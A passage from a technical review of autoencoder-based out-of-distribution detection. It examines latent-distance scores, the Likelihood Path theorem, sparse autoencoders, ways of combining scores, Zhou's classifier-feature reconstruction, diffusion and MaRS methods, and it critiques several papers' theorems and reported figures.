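That estimate needs enough data. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compared several scores for a network that predicts its own next latent state. Reconstruction error was among the worst. Mahalanobis distance had the highest OOD detection accuracy, at 100%, but it tended to overfit the calibration set. For example, if the covariance matrix is estimated from 100 Gaussian calibration codes of 50 numbers each, those codes have an average squared distance of 49.5, while new ID codes average about 104. A threshold set on the calibration codes would therefore reject most new ID inputs.

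### Latent distance must reflect a relevant difference

The reconstruction loss does not determine distances in latent space. In the two-dimensional example, the linear network's ID codes run from 0 to 1.41. If the encoder shrinks any excess above 1.41 by a factor of 10,000 and the decoder undoes the shrinking, the network's output stays the same for every input, and so do the training loss and all reconstruction errors. But the code of (100,100) falls from 141.4 to 1.43, which reduces its distance from the mean from 345 standard deviations to 1.77. The end of the ID segment is 1.73 standard deviations from the mean.

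Mahalanobis distance corrects for linear changes of scale in latent space, but not for nonlinear ones. The density of Pidhorskyi and colleagues accounts for nonlinear changes because it includes how much the decoder stretches the latent space at each point.

A common remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the encoder can shrink or stretch distances:

c‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖ ≤ C‖x₁ − x₂‖,

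for fixed positive numbers c and C. The lower limit prevents collapse. For images, though, pixel distance is often the wrong distance to preserve, because moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most pixel values but not the subject. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) therefore states the requirement in terms of semantic distance: inputs with very different codes should differ in meaning, and inputs that differ in meaning should not share a code. Nobody has a general formula for semantic distance, so this is easier to state than to enforce.

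A distance can work for some changes to the input and fail for another. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied Mahalanobis distance to features from a classifier of brain recordings, rather than to autoencoder codes. It was better than the other classifier-based scores at detecting recordings with resampled signals, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode, but it did worse than chance after a high-pass filter had removed slow components of the signal. The filter may have moved the features towards the centre of the training data, much as blurring can lower an image's reconstruction error.

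### What the Likelihood Path theorem guarantees

Latent scores miss inputs that the encoder merges with ID inputs, and reconstruction error misses inputs that the network copies well. Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, argue that an input far from the ID data cannot easily escape both scores. They call the underlying idea the likelihood path principle and prove a theorem about variational autoencoders. It uses these quantities:

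- m_inter is the distance between typical ID and typical OOD inputs. "Typical" excludes a fraction ε_ID of ID inputs and a fraction ε_OOD of OOD inputs.
- m_intra is the largest reconstruction error on any ID input, which must be less than half of m_inter.
- L is, as before, the most that the decoder's output can change when a code moves by one unit. A decoder with this limit is called L-Lipschitz.
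- K and k limit how far apart inputs with similar codes can be. If the encoder is co-Lipschitz, inputs whose codes fit in a ball of diameter δ are at most Kδ + k apart.

The theorem assumes that the encoder is co-Lipschitz or that the decoder is L-Lipschitz with L no larger than K. It considers a random ID input and a random OOD input. With probability at least 1 − ε_ID − ε_OOD, at least one of the following should then be true:

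- The encoder's means for the two inputs are at least (m_inter − k)/K apart, and so are its standard deviations.
- The OOD input's reconstruction error is at least (1 − L/2K)m_inter − m_intra + kL/2K.

The main idea is the earlier lower bound on the error, dist(r, X) − η − Lρ, applied to one pair of inputs. If the code of a typical OOD input r is δ away from the code of a typical ID input x, the triangle inequality gives

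‖r − D(E(r))‖ + Lδ ≥ m_inter − m_intra.

The error and the latent distance therefore cannot both be small, whatever the encoder. If m_inter is 10, m_intra is 1 and L is 5, an OOD input whose code is 0.2 away from an ID code has an error of at least 8. If its error is below 2, its code is more than 1.4 away from every typical ID code.

The published theorem is stronger than its proof supports. The proof shows that the means and standard deviations are far apart when taken together, not that each is far apart on its own. An encoder can be co-Lipschitz through its means while giving every input the same standard deviations, which makes the distance between the standard deviations zero. For the reconstruction bound, the proof finds one pair of inputs that the encoder handles badly and then applies the result to random pairs. The inequality above repairs most of this. It gives exactly the stated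 bound on the error whenever the codes, with means and standard deviations taken together, are less than (m_inter − k)/2K apart, which is half the stated latent distance.

The theorem's "high probability" also depends on the data. In one of the paper's examples, ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD inputs from 0.75 to 1.75. For a separation of 0.25, the theorem covers only half of all pairs.

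The co-Lipschitz assumption is hard to satisfy. If a continuous encoder's code has fewer dimensions than the input, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that every sphere in input space contains two opposite points with the same code. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, these points can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite k works for all inputs. For one-dimensional codes, *On fiber diameters of continuous maps* (2015) proves the stronger result that, for any distance M, every input outside some bounded region shares its code with another input at least M away. The restriction is milder when pixels lie between 0 and 1. A sphere of radius 0.5 around a mid-grey image fits inside the space of possible images, so k must be at least 1. The proof needs the assumption to hold only between typical ID and typical OOD inputs. It may hold there, but nobody can check without knowing the OOD inputs.

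The decoder assumption is easier to satisfy, since any ordinary ReLU or sigmoid decoder has a finite L. But a large L makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. If L is 500 in the numerical example, an OOD code only 0.02 away from an ID code may have an error of zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that both properties are hard to check and that it is unclear how to enforce them.

Their detector also departs from the theorem. Comparing a new code with many ID codes is slow, so they use the length of the vector of means instead, reasoning that ID codes lie near a spherical shell. This works only if ID codes cover the whole shell. If they all lie near (10,0), an OOD code at (−10,0) is about 20 units away but has about the same length.

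In their tests two years ago, the detector combined this length with the reconstruction error and the length of the vector of standard deviations. When the ID data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUROC was 99% for photographs of house numbers. It was only 62% for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other subjects, and 53% for mirrored CIFAR-10 images. The theorem is little help in the last two cases because many of the OOD images lie close to the ID distribution.

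### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder limits how many latent numbers can be active at once, but not how many there are in total. Researchers often train one on the internal activations of another network, because its individual latent numbers tend to correspond to recognisable concepts.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of image classifiers. For a vision transformer, each code had 2,048 numbers, and they set all but the 128 or 384 most active to zero. They scored an image without using the decoder, by computing the cosine similarity between its code and the mean code of the class that the classifier predicted, then averaging over the layers. A low similarity indicates an OOD input.

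They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the ID data and tested images with unfamiliar content. On the vision transformer, their detector's average AUROC was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the best alternative, a Mahalanobis distance on classifier features. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the lead was only 0.3 percentage points, and another method had a slightly better FPR95. The hardest test used categories that resemble ImageNet's. Even on the vision transformer, the detector accepted 84% of those images at the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

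The best layer depended on the OOD data. Texture images and artificially corrupted photographs were easier to detect in earlier layers, while some unfamiliar objects were easiest to detect in the last one. This would be expected if later layers discard details the classifier does not need. Using several layers improved the AUROC on every dataset.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the latent code, so it can't detect an input whose code is unusual only in length. For example, multiplying every latent number by 100 leaves the score unchanged. Karmacharya and colleagues nevertheless found that it worked better overall than the other distances they tried, and they suggest that which concepts are active matters more than how strongly they are active.

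*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect unusual inputs to language models. Its score combines the number of active latent features with the reconstruction error. The reasoning is that an unusual text activates more features, often rare ones, and that the autoencoder may still reconstruct it badly. Karmacharya and colleagues' design fixes how many features may be active, so the number of active features cannot serve as a signal there.

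### Sums and products

The simplest way to combine reconstruction error with a latent score is to add them, as Denouden and colleagues did after using ID data to put them on the same scale. The sum works well when both scores are informative. Suppose that reconstruction error separates ID from OOD inputs by two standard deviations, with Gaussian scores of equal spread, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Adding an independent latent score that separates them equally well raises the AUROC to 98%, but adding one that contains no information lowers it to 84%. ID data cannot show which score will be informative about future OOD inputs.

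Zhou's formula multiplies ID probabilities instead. The difference matters most when one score looks normal and the other does not. The example below gives each input a probability of being ID based on its error and another based on its code:

| Input | From error | From code | Average of the two | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Perfect copy, strange code | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
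| Both moderately unusual | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The average rates the perfect copy as highly as the ordinary input. The product rates it as the least normal of the three, because either factor alone can make the result close to zero. Multiplying the raw error by the latent distance would instead rate the point (100,100) as perfectly normal, because its error of zero makes the product zero.

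Multiplying densities is also risky because a density, unlike a probability, can be arbitrarily high, so a very high density in one factor can cancel a low one in the other. Huang and colleagues describe this problem in variational autoencoders, where the likelihood of an image is the product of a reconstruction term and a latent term. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a standard estimate of this likelihood detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 8%, while their detector, which kept the scores separate until the end, reached 99%.

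The product of two percentile scores needs its own threshold. If the scores are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 on ID inputs, their product falls below 0.05 for about 20% of those inputs, not 5%. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) combines an autoencoder's reconstruction error with the score from a conventional radar detector. It converts both to p-values, the probability of a score at least as extreme when there is no target, and adds their weighted logarithms, which is equivalent to taking a weighted product. It then sets the threshold using target-free data, so the false-alarm rate holds even if the two scores are not independent.

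Adding or multiplying scores cannot reveal an unusual combination of individually ordinary scores. If error and latent distance normally rise together, an input with a fairly large distance and a fairly small error is suspicious, like (1,−1) in the example with correlated codes. A Mahalanobis distance computed on the scores can detect this. Huang and colleagues compared this approach, using their three scores, with COPOD, which in effect multiplies the tail probabilities of the separate scores. COPOD had the higher AUROC in nine of thirteen tests and the lower one in two, so allowing for the correlations did not generally improve detection.

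## Does reconstructing classifier features satisfy both preconditions?

Compressing the latent space makes S_ID easier to recognise but leaves the decoder less information for reconstructing the input. An OOD detector often protects a classifier, whose penultimate layer, the last before its class scores, already summarises each image in a fairly short vector, v. Zhou tries to avoid the trade-off by training the autoencoder to reconstruct v instead of the image. By that layer, the classifier has dropped much of the pixel detail irrelevant to its classes, so a small code may be enough to reconstruct v.

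Reconstructing features changes what the preconditions guarantee. Let V be the set of features of all ID images. The detector tests whether an input's feature vector v lies in V, and the lower bound on the reconstruction error depends on the distance from v to V. If an OOD image has exactly the same features as an ID image, that distance is zero, and the detector accepts the image as ID even if the autoencoder meets both preconditions perfectly in feature space. For example, a classifier trained only to distinguish cars from ships might give a bus the features of a car.

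### The algorithm

Zhou's procedure has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID images, then freeze it.
2. Multiply v by a matrix W to get one number per class. These numbers are called logits. W starts as a copy of the classifier's own last layer.
3. Divide the logits by a "temperature" T of 100 and apply the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. The result is the latent code.
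4. Train one decoder, D₁, to rebuild v from Wv, and another, D₂, to rebuild Wv/T from the softmax output.
5. At the same time, train W with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It equals −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class, computed here without the temperature.
6. On 2,000 held-out ID images, record the mean and standard deviation of the largest softmax probability and of each decoder's error.

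Cross-entropy compresses the softmax outputs of ID images by pushing them towards the corners of the space, where one class has nearly all the probability.

The score of a new image is the product of three numbers. The first is the share of ID images with a smaller top probability than the new image. The other two are the shares of ID images with larger errors under D₁ and D₂. Zhou estimates all three from Gaussians fitted to the held-out data. A low score marks the image as OOD. The method needs class labels but no OOD examples.

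### One decoder for each encoding step

The product comes from applying Zhou's earlier factorisation layer by layer. Write f₁ for the logits and f₂ for the softmax output, and let F₁ and F₂ be the sets of values that they take on ID images. If v is in V, then f₁ is in F₁ and f₂ is in F₂ by definition, so

P(v ∈ V) = P(v ∈ V, f₁ ∈ F₁, f₂ ∈ F₂).

The product rule splits the right-hand side into

P(f₂ ∈ F₂) × P(f₁ ∈ F₁ | f₂ ∈ F₂) × P(v ∈ V | f₁ ∈ F₁, f₂ ∈ F₂).

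Zhou then assumes that the encoder is a Markov process, in which each layer's output depends only on the output of the layer before. Once f₁ is in F₁, f₂ must be in F₂, so the second condition in the last factor is redundant:

P(v ∈ V) = P(f₂ ∈ F₂) × P(f₁ ∈ F₁ | f₂ ∈ F₂) × P(v ∈ V | f₁ ∈ F₁).

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability that v is in V is 0.36. An encoder with more layers adds more factors.

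The Markov assumption holds automatically here because an ordinary encoder has no randomness. If an image has the same logits as some ID image, it also has the same softmax output. The more important assumption, which is also required with a single decoder, is that the reconstruction error alone is enough to estimate each conditional factor.

The layered version keeps the original guarantee. Suppose D₂ maps every code in F₂ to the (scaled) logits of an ID image, and D₁ maps all logits in F₁ to features in V. An OOD feature v, which lies outside V, must then fail at least one check. If its softmax output lies outside F₂, it fails that check. If its softmax output lies inside F₂ but its logits lie outside F₁, D₂ cannot return those logits. If both lie inside, D₁ returns a feature in V, which cannot be v. As before, the guarantee is only that some error exceeds zero.

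Zhou argues that the layered precondition is easier to meet because each decoder only has to recover what one layer discards. The real benefit is more accurate reconstruction of ID inputs, because D₁ works from the true logits rather than logits already damaged by the softmax. The precondition does not require this added accuracy.

D₁ has a much harder task than D₂. Softmax discards only the average logit, because adding a constant to every logit leaves its output unchanged. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities. D₂ therefore only has to estimate the average logit, and could calculate every logit from that and the probabilities. D₁ has to reconstruct the whole feature from one number per class, which is 10 numbers for a 10-class classifier.

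### Why raw error fails on features

Within each of its linear regions, a ReLU autoencoder computes Γx + B, so the triangle inequality limits its error:

‖x − Γx − B‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖.

Zhou concludes that features with a smaller norm (length) tend to have smaller reconstruction errors. Classifiers often produce short feature vectors for OOD images, so these images could get low errors for that reason alone.

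The bound makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because it is an upper limit and the actual error may be far below it. For instance, a long feature has no error if the network happens to reproduce it, although Zhou says that the error becomes arbitrarily large as the norm grows. A feature of nearly zero length has an error of about ‖B‖, which may be large if the decoder's default output is a typical ID feature. Zhou's experiments provide better evidence. Raw feature error gave an AUROC of only 7.5% on cropped images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, which means the ranking was almost completely backwards.

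Zhou's remedy is to divide the error by the norm of the original feature:

‖v/‖v‖ − ṽ/‖v‖‖ = ‖v − ṽ‖/‖v‖,

where ṽ is the reconstruction. Take the feature (3, 4), which has norm 5, and suppose that the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2). Halving both vectors halves the raw error and leaves the normalised error unchanged:

| Feature | Reconstruction | Raw error | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 1 | 0.2 |
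| (1.5, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Zhou's version divides both the feature and its reconstruction by the feature's norm, so the error ignores overall scale but still penalises a reconstruction of the wrong length. Dividing each vector by its own norm would turn both a feature of (3, 4) and a reconstruction of (2.4, 3.2) into (0.6, 0.8), and the error would be zero.

### What each change contributed

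Zhou tested the changes one at a time, starting from an image autoencoder called latent space autoregression. The ID data were CIFAR-100, small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and the classifier was a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers. Two of the OOD sets came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with the images cropped in one set and resized in the other.

| Version | Cropped: AUROC | Cropped: FPR95 | Resized: AUROC | Resized: FPR95 |
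|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, raw distance | 89.2% | 42.0% | 89.4% | 51.2% |
| Features, raw distance | 36.7% | 99.5% | 80.1% | 78.8% |
| Features, normalised distance | 98.6% | 5.9% | 95.2% | 20.3% |
| Softmax encoder, one decoder | 99.1% | 3.0% | 96.4% | 17.7% |
| Softmax encoder, two decoders | 91.3% | 0.2% | 90.8% | 2.5% |
| Two decoders, stabilised | 99.4% | 1.5% | 98.4% | 6.6% |

Reconstructing features instead of pixels made detection much worse until Zhou also normalised the distance. Normalisation produced most of the improvement on the cropped images. The second decoder matters more on the resized images, where the stabilised version cut the FPR95 from 17.7% to 6.6%.

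The 0.2% FPR95 in Zhou's abstract comes from the unstabilised version, which has an AUROC of 91.3%. Under the standard definitions, these two figures can't both be right. If a threshold accepts 95% of ID images and only 0.2% of OOD images, a random ID image and a random OOD image fall on the correct sides of it with probability 0.95 × 0.998, so the AUROC must be at least 94.8%. The same problem affects this version's results on all five OOD sets. Scores that round to zero might be the cause. If 17% of ID images and every OOD image tied at zero, the AUROC would be 91.5%, but any threshold that accepted 95% of ID images would also accept every OOD image. The stabilised version's figures, an FPR95 of 1.5% and an AUROC of 99.4%, are the ones to use.

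Stabilising means widening each fitted Gaussian by ten standard deviations. An error five standard deviations above the ID average then contributes a factor of 0.32 instead of 0.0000003. This prevents scores from collapsing to zero, but it also makes the product rank inputs nearly as a plain sum of standardised scores would, because the logarithm of each widened factor falls almost in a straight line within a few standard deviations of the average. Only an extreme value can still rule out an input by itself. Zhou's best results therefore depend less on multiplying probabilities than the derivation suggests.

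### The price of confident features

The detector worked less well with DenseNet, a convolutional network that connects each layer to every later layer. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet was 14.8%, ten times the Wide-ResNet figure, and the AUROC was 97.1%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the detector accepted 14.6% of resized LSUN images, while an ensemble of five classifiers accepted 0.8%.

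Zhou attributes the difference to confidence. The method needs ID images to land close to the corners of the softmax space, so Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that tends to make predictions less extreme. For the DenseNet, dropping it raised the AUROC on cropped TinyImageNet from 96.1% to 97.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 77% to 72% on CIFAR-100 and from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10. The Wide-ResNet's accuracy fell by only one percentage point on each dataset. The abstract's claim that the method does not harm accuracy is true only of the detector, which leaves a finished classifier unchanged. Following the training advice may make the classifier noticeably less accurate.

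All five OOD sets also differed from the ID photographs in more ways than subject matter. The two cropped sets had black borders, which Jiang, Ge and colleagues removed before running their own tests in *READ* (2023). Zhou gives no result for the harder task of telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

### Does high softmax confidence show membership of S_ID?

Zhou's first factor is supposed to check the latent precondition. Zhou defines Q as the set of softmax outputs that give the correct class a probability above 1 − δ. A well-trained classifier puts ID images in Q, so S_ID lies inside Q. If δ is small enough, Q is so small that each of its points could be the output for some ID image, so Q also lies inside S_ID, and any high-confidence output would belong to S_ID.

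The first half fails for many ID images outside the training set. A classifier with 77% accuracy mislabels 23% of them, and the correct class gets a probability of at most 0.5 on each mislabeled image. Some of these images still pass because the detector uses the top class whether or not it is correct. If the classifier assigns no class a high probability, an ID image gets a low first factor even though its code belongs to S_ID by definition.

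The second half does not account for which classes share the remaining probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and aeroplane. The outputs (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.02) are equally confident, but perhaps no ID image produces the second. The two outputs are close together, so a smooth decoder will produce similar reconstructions from them, and the mistake may do little harm.

Temperature creates a larger gap between the argument and the detector. If one of 100 logits leads all the others by 10, the ordinary softmax gives its class a probability of 99.6%, close to a corner. With T = 100, the probability is 1.1%, barely above the 1% of an even split. The argument about corners therefore describes a different vector from the one that the detector scores. At such a high temperature, the top probability is approximately

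(1/C)(1 + (top logit − average logit)/T),

where C is the number of classes. In effect, the first factor measures how far the top logit stands above the average. Halving v halves this lead. The factor thus restores the information about length that the normalised error removes, and this time short features count as suspicious.

But the first factor never penalises features for being too long. If an input's features point in the same direction as an ID image's but are ten times as long, its logits lie far outside anything seen in training, yet the first factor rises towards 1. If D₁ has no bias terms, its normalised error stays the same. D₂ might still catch the input, because softmax does not scale in proportion to its input. As with the point (100,100), the code lies beyond the far edge of the encoded training region, but a one-sided test treats it as inside.

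Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU classifier's top probability on OOD inputs can be arbitrarily high. This is consistent with Zhou's claim, which allows an OOD image to have a code inside S_ID. However, the first factor cannot exclude OOD images with high top probabilities, so detecting them depends on the reconstruction errors.

The reconstruction errors have to detect the many OOD inputs that softmax confidence misses. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Jiang and colleagues found that softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 82% over nine OOD sets. Adding a temperature and a small adjustment to the input lowered this only to 77%. With ImageNet as ID, *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 58% for softmax confidence, and 90% on a set called ImageNet-O. None of these tests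 used Zhou's classifiers, but the ablation also suggests that confidence helps little. Adding the softmax encoder, the cross-entropy loss and the confidence factor together raised the AUROC on cropped TinyImageNet by only half a percentage point.

### Reconstruction without a trained decoder

Wang and colleagues replace the trained autoencoder with a projection. They take the weight matrix of the classifier's last layer, find its main directions by singular value decomposition, and keep enough of them to account for about 90% of the sum of the singular values. They scale each feature to length 1 and project it onto these directions. If the projection has length s, the reconstruction error is √(1 − s²), so they use s as the score. For example, if the feature is (3, 4) and only the first axis is kept, s is 0.6 and the error is 0.8, and both stay the same if the feature is doubled or halved.

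This detector needs only the classifier and no training data. With ImageNet as ID and a ResNet-50 classifier, its AUROC averaged 89.3% over five OOD sets, compared with 82.0% for softmax confidence. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, its AUROC was only 75.3%, compared with 74.8% for softmax confidence, and it accepted 87.5% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold.

Like a linear autoencoder on pixels, the method gives zero error to any mixture of the chosen directions, including mixtures that no ID image would produce.

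### Noise in place of a bottleneck

Two years after Zhou's paper, *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used noise instead of a bottleneck. It applied a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise deliberately added to data, to features.

They pass each image through an encoder already trained on ImageNet, usually EfficientNet-b4, and take features from five stages of the network, from early layers that respond to colour and texture to late ones that respond to objects. They average each feature map over the image, standardise each stage's numbers to mean 0 and variance 1, and join them into a vector z₀ of 720 numbers. Then they add noise:

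z_t = √ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. If ᾱ_t is 0.9, for example, the vector keeps 95% of its original size and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. A network of 16 blocks, trained only on ID features, estimates z₀ from z_t and refines its estimate over several steps.

The amount of noise limits how much of the input the network can copy, as latent size does in an autoencoder. Too little noise lets the network recover ID and OOD features equally well, and too much makes it reconstruct both badly. Yang and colleagues got the best results at about steps 3 to 10 out of 100, but they found this range by looking at OOD results. A user without OOD data therefore has much the same problem choosing the noise level as choosing a bottleneck size.

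Zhou's latent precondition has no exact equivalent here. Gaussian noise can turn any feature into any other vector, so any noised OOD feature could also have come from ID data. Instead, the noise must be large enough to hide the difference between OOD and ID features. An ideal network then returns an average of the ID features that could have produced z_t, and the reconstruction moves away from the OOD original. That average may not be an ID feature itself, because it can fall between two groups of them, so the decoder precondition isn't guaranteed either.

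Yang and colleagues compared two main scores, the mean squared error and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction, averaged over the five stages. The AUROCs were:

| ID data | OOD data | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 96.9% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 86.4% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 85.6% |
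| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.5% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet100 | iNaturalist | 86.6% | 84.6% |

The cosine score was excellent on the six sets, which include house numbers, textures and scenes. It was worse than squared error on photographs of similar style but different subjects, and slightly worse than softmax confidence, which reached 86.1%, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

How the scores weight the stages may explain this pattern. The last stage supplies 448 of the 720 numbers, so it makes up 62% of the squared error but only a fifth of the cosine score, which gives far more weight to early stages. That should help when OOD images have unfamiliar textures or colours and hurt when only the objects are new. The failures that Yang and colleagues show fit this explanation. The OOD images that passed as CIFAR-10 included cars and ships, which are CIFAR-10 categories, and images with similar colours.

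The method processed about 1,000 images a second, nearly as many as softmax confidence (1,060) and far more than a diffusion model that reconstructs pixels (11). Yang and colleagues trained it for 150 epochs on a single gaming graphics card. These figures exclude the compute used to train the encoder, which someone else had already trained on ImageNet.

How much the diffusion model itself adds is less clear. On the same features, with CIFAR-10 as ID and seven OOD sets, an autoencoder averaged 81.2%, a variational autoencoder 96.8% and the diffusion model 99.8%. The autoencoder was the diffusion network without its information about the noise level. Its blocks add corrections to their input, and its internal layers have 1,440 numbers for a 720-number feature, so nothing prevents it from copying its input. It is therefore a poor stand-in for Zhou's compressed autoencoder. The variational autoencoder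 is the fairer comparison, and it averaged only three points below the diffusion model.

### How much comes from the pretrained features?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the encoder, and more recent work suggests that the encoder can matter more than the detector. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested 59 pairings of a pretrained network with a detection task, in both vision and language. It left each network unchanged and applied two very different detectors to its features. One measures the Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and uses the slope and curvature of the estimated log density, with no reconstruction error.

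For weaker networks, which detector did better depended on the data. With features from the older language model BERT, for example, ReSCOPED did better on one language benchmark and the Mahalanobis distance did better on the other. As the networks got larger and better, both detectors improved and the gap between them became negligible. If a single mean and covariance do as well as a diffusion model, the features must already separate ID from OOD inputs in a simple way.

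On the hardest of the earlier tests, with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% using features from DINOv3-L, a large vision network trained without labels. None of the scores that Yang and colleagues tried got above 73% on this pair. The newer features are the most likely reason for most of the gap, but the two studies also used different scores, so the features can't be credited with all of it.

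Zhou's features come from a classifier trained only on ID images, and that training does not reward keeping distinctions that matter only for OOD images. A network trained on a much broader collection may keep them. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2 features work well for detection, and that simply fine-tuning the network on ID data makes them worse because it loses some of its ability to generalise. Fort and colleagues (2021) had recommended fine-tuning for OOD images that resemble the ID data. Barkley and colleagues come close to those fine-tuned results with frozen features, so the advice may have depended on the networks available at the time.

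A pretrained encoder makes an OOD image less likely to have the same features as an ID image, but it doesn't make either precondition true. When the features are the same, no detector that uses only those features can tell the two images apart.

### Weighting the residual

Even when an autoencoder uses good features, its score can ignore information in the reconstruction errors. Jiang and colleagues made an early attempt to use more of this information. Their autoencoder reconstructs pixels, but they pass both the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and take the Mahalanobis distance between the two sets of features, using the within-class feature covariance. With CIFAR-10 as ID, this score averaged an AUROC of 75.4% over nine OOD sets, compared with 90.2% for the distance to the nearest class mean. Adding the two scores together raised the AUROC only to 90.8%, but reduced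 the FPR95 from 46% to 38%.

In *MaRS*, published in June 2026, a frozen vision network turns a medical image into a feature vector z, and a small autoencoder with 128 latent dimensions reconstructs it as ẑ. The score is the squared Mahalanobis length of the residual z − ẑ, using the covariance of the residuals on ID images. Suppose that ID residuals have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 0.01. A residual of (2, 0) has length 2 and a score of 1, which is ordinary. A residual of (0, 0.5) is a quarter as long but scores 25. Euclidean length would rank the first residual as more anomalous.

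In its main example, images of cells from tissue samples, fewer than a third of the residual directions contained over 90% of the ID variance. The ratio of OOD to ID residual energy was 1.64 times as large in the remaining, low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Ordinary reconstruction error gives the low-variance directions almost no weight.

The AUROCs on five tests were:

| Test | Autoencoder, plain distance | Mahalanobis distance on features | MaRS |
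|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, different scanner | 86.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Cells, other cancers or species | 77.8% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Cells, unrelated samples | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Chest X-rays, children instead of adults | 92.7% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Skin lesions of another type | 50.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Average | 81.6% | 85.3% | 86.0% |

Reweighting the residual clearly helped the autoencoder, by more than four points on average. MaRS beat a Mahalanobis distance on the features by only 0.7 points, though that method needs class labels and MaRS does not. The paper's claim that this smaller difference is statistically significant is doubtful, because the test pairs three runs of MaRS on each dataset with three copies of the same Mahalanobis result. There are really only five comparisons, one per dataset, and MaRS won three. With five pairs, the same test could not give a two-sided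 p-value below 0.06 even if MaRS had won all five.

On skin lesions, no method did much better than chance. The ID training set had only 1,535 images, and the OOD lesions differ from them in ways that a general-purpose vision network may not represent well. On the X-rays and skin lesions, the Mahalanobis distance on features generally did worse with a medium-sized network than with a small one, while MaRS held up better. This fits poorly with the trend that Barkley and colleagues found, and suggests that the trend may not hold for medical images with few training examples.

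Normalisation helped in Zhou and hurt in MaRS, but the two papers normalise different things. Zhou divides the feature's reconstruction error by the feature's norm, which changes only the score. Without this step the error was useless, because OOD features with small norms looked normal. MaRS got worse when it used features from after the network's final normalisation layer, which changes the features before the autoencoder sees them and evens out the variances that MaRS relies on. MaRS's score still depends on scale, since halving a feature and its reconstruction cuts the score to a quarter. If OOD features were much shorter than ID ones, as in Zhou's tests, MaRS could therefore also make them look normal. Dividing each residual by its feature's norm before estimating the covariance would combine the two ideas, but the MaRS paper doesn't test this.

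MaRS still leaves the latent precondition unchecked, because a feature that the autoencoder copies exactly has a residual, and therefore a score, of zero.

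## Can training stop an autoencoder from reconstructing unfamiliar inputs?

No weighting of the residual can detect an exact copy, so the alternative is to train the network not to copy OOD inputs. Bauer's condition is that f(x) = x if and only if x is normal. Ordinary training teaches the network to reproduce normal inputs, which is the "if" half, but does nothing to ensure the "only if" half, that it fails to reproduce other inputs.

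### What the ordinary loss leaves free

Write l(x) for the reconstruction error and ⟨ ⟩ for an average. Each step of ordinary training moves the network's weights θ in the direction

−⟨∇_θ l(x)⟩_data,

where the average covers only training inputs. Errors on OOD inputs still change, because every input passes through the same weights, but nothing in the formula steers them upwards.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) describes an autoencoder trained on MNIST digits that also reconstructed all-black images, digit fragments, and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned the identity map.

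### Memory modules

In 2019, Gong and colleagues proposed the memory-augmented autoencoder (MemAE), one of the first direct remedies. During training, the network stores prototype codes for ID data in a memory. The decoder receives a mixture of the prototypes most similar to the input's code instead of the code itself, so it reconstructs even OOD inputs from ID prototypes.

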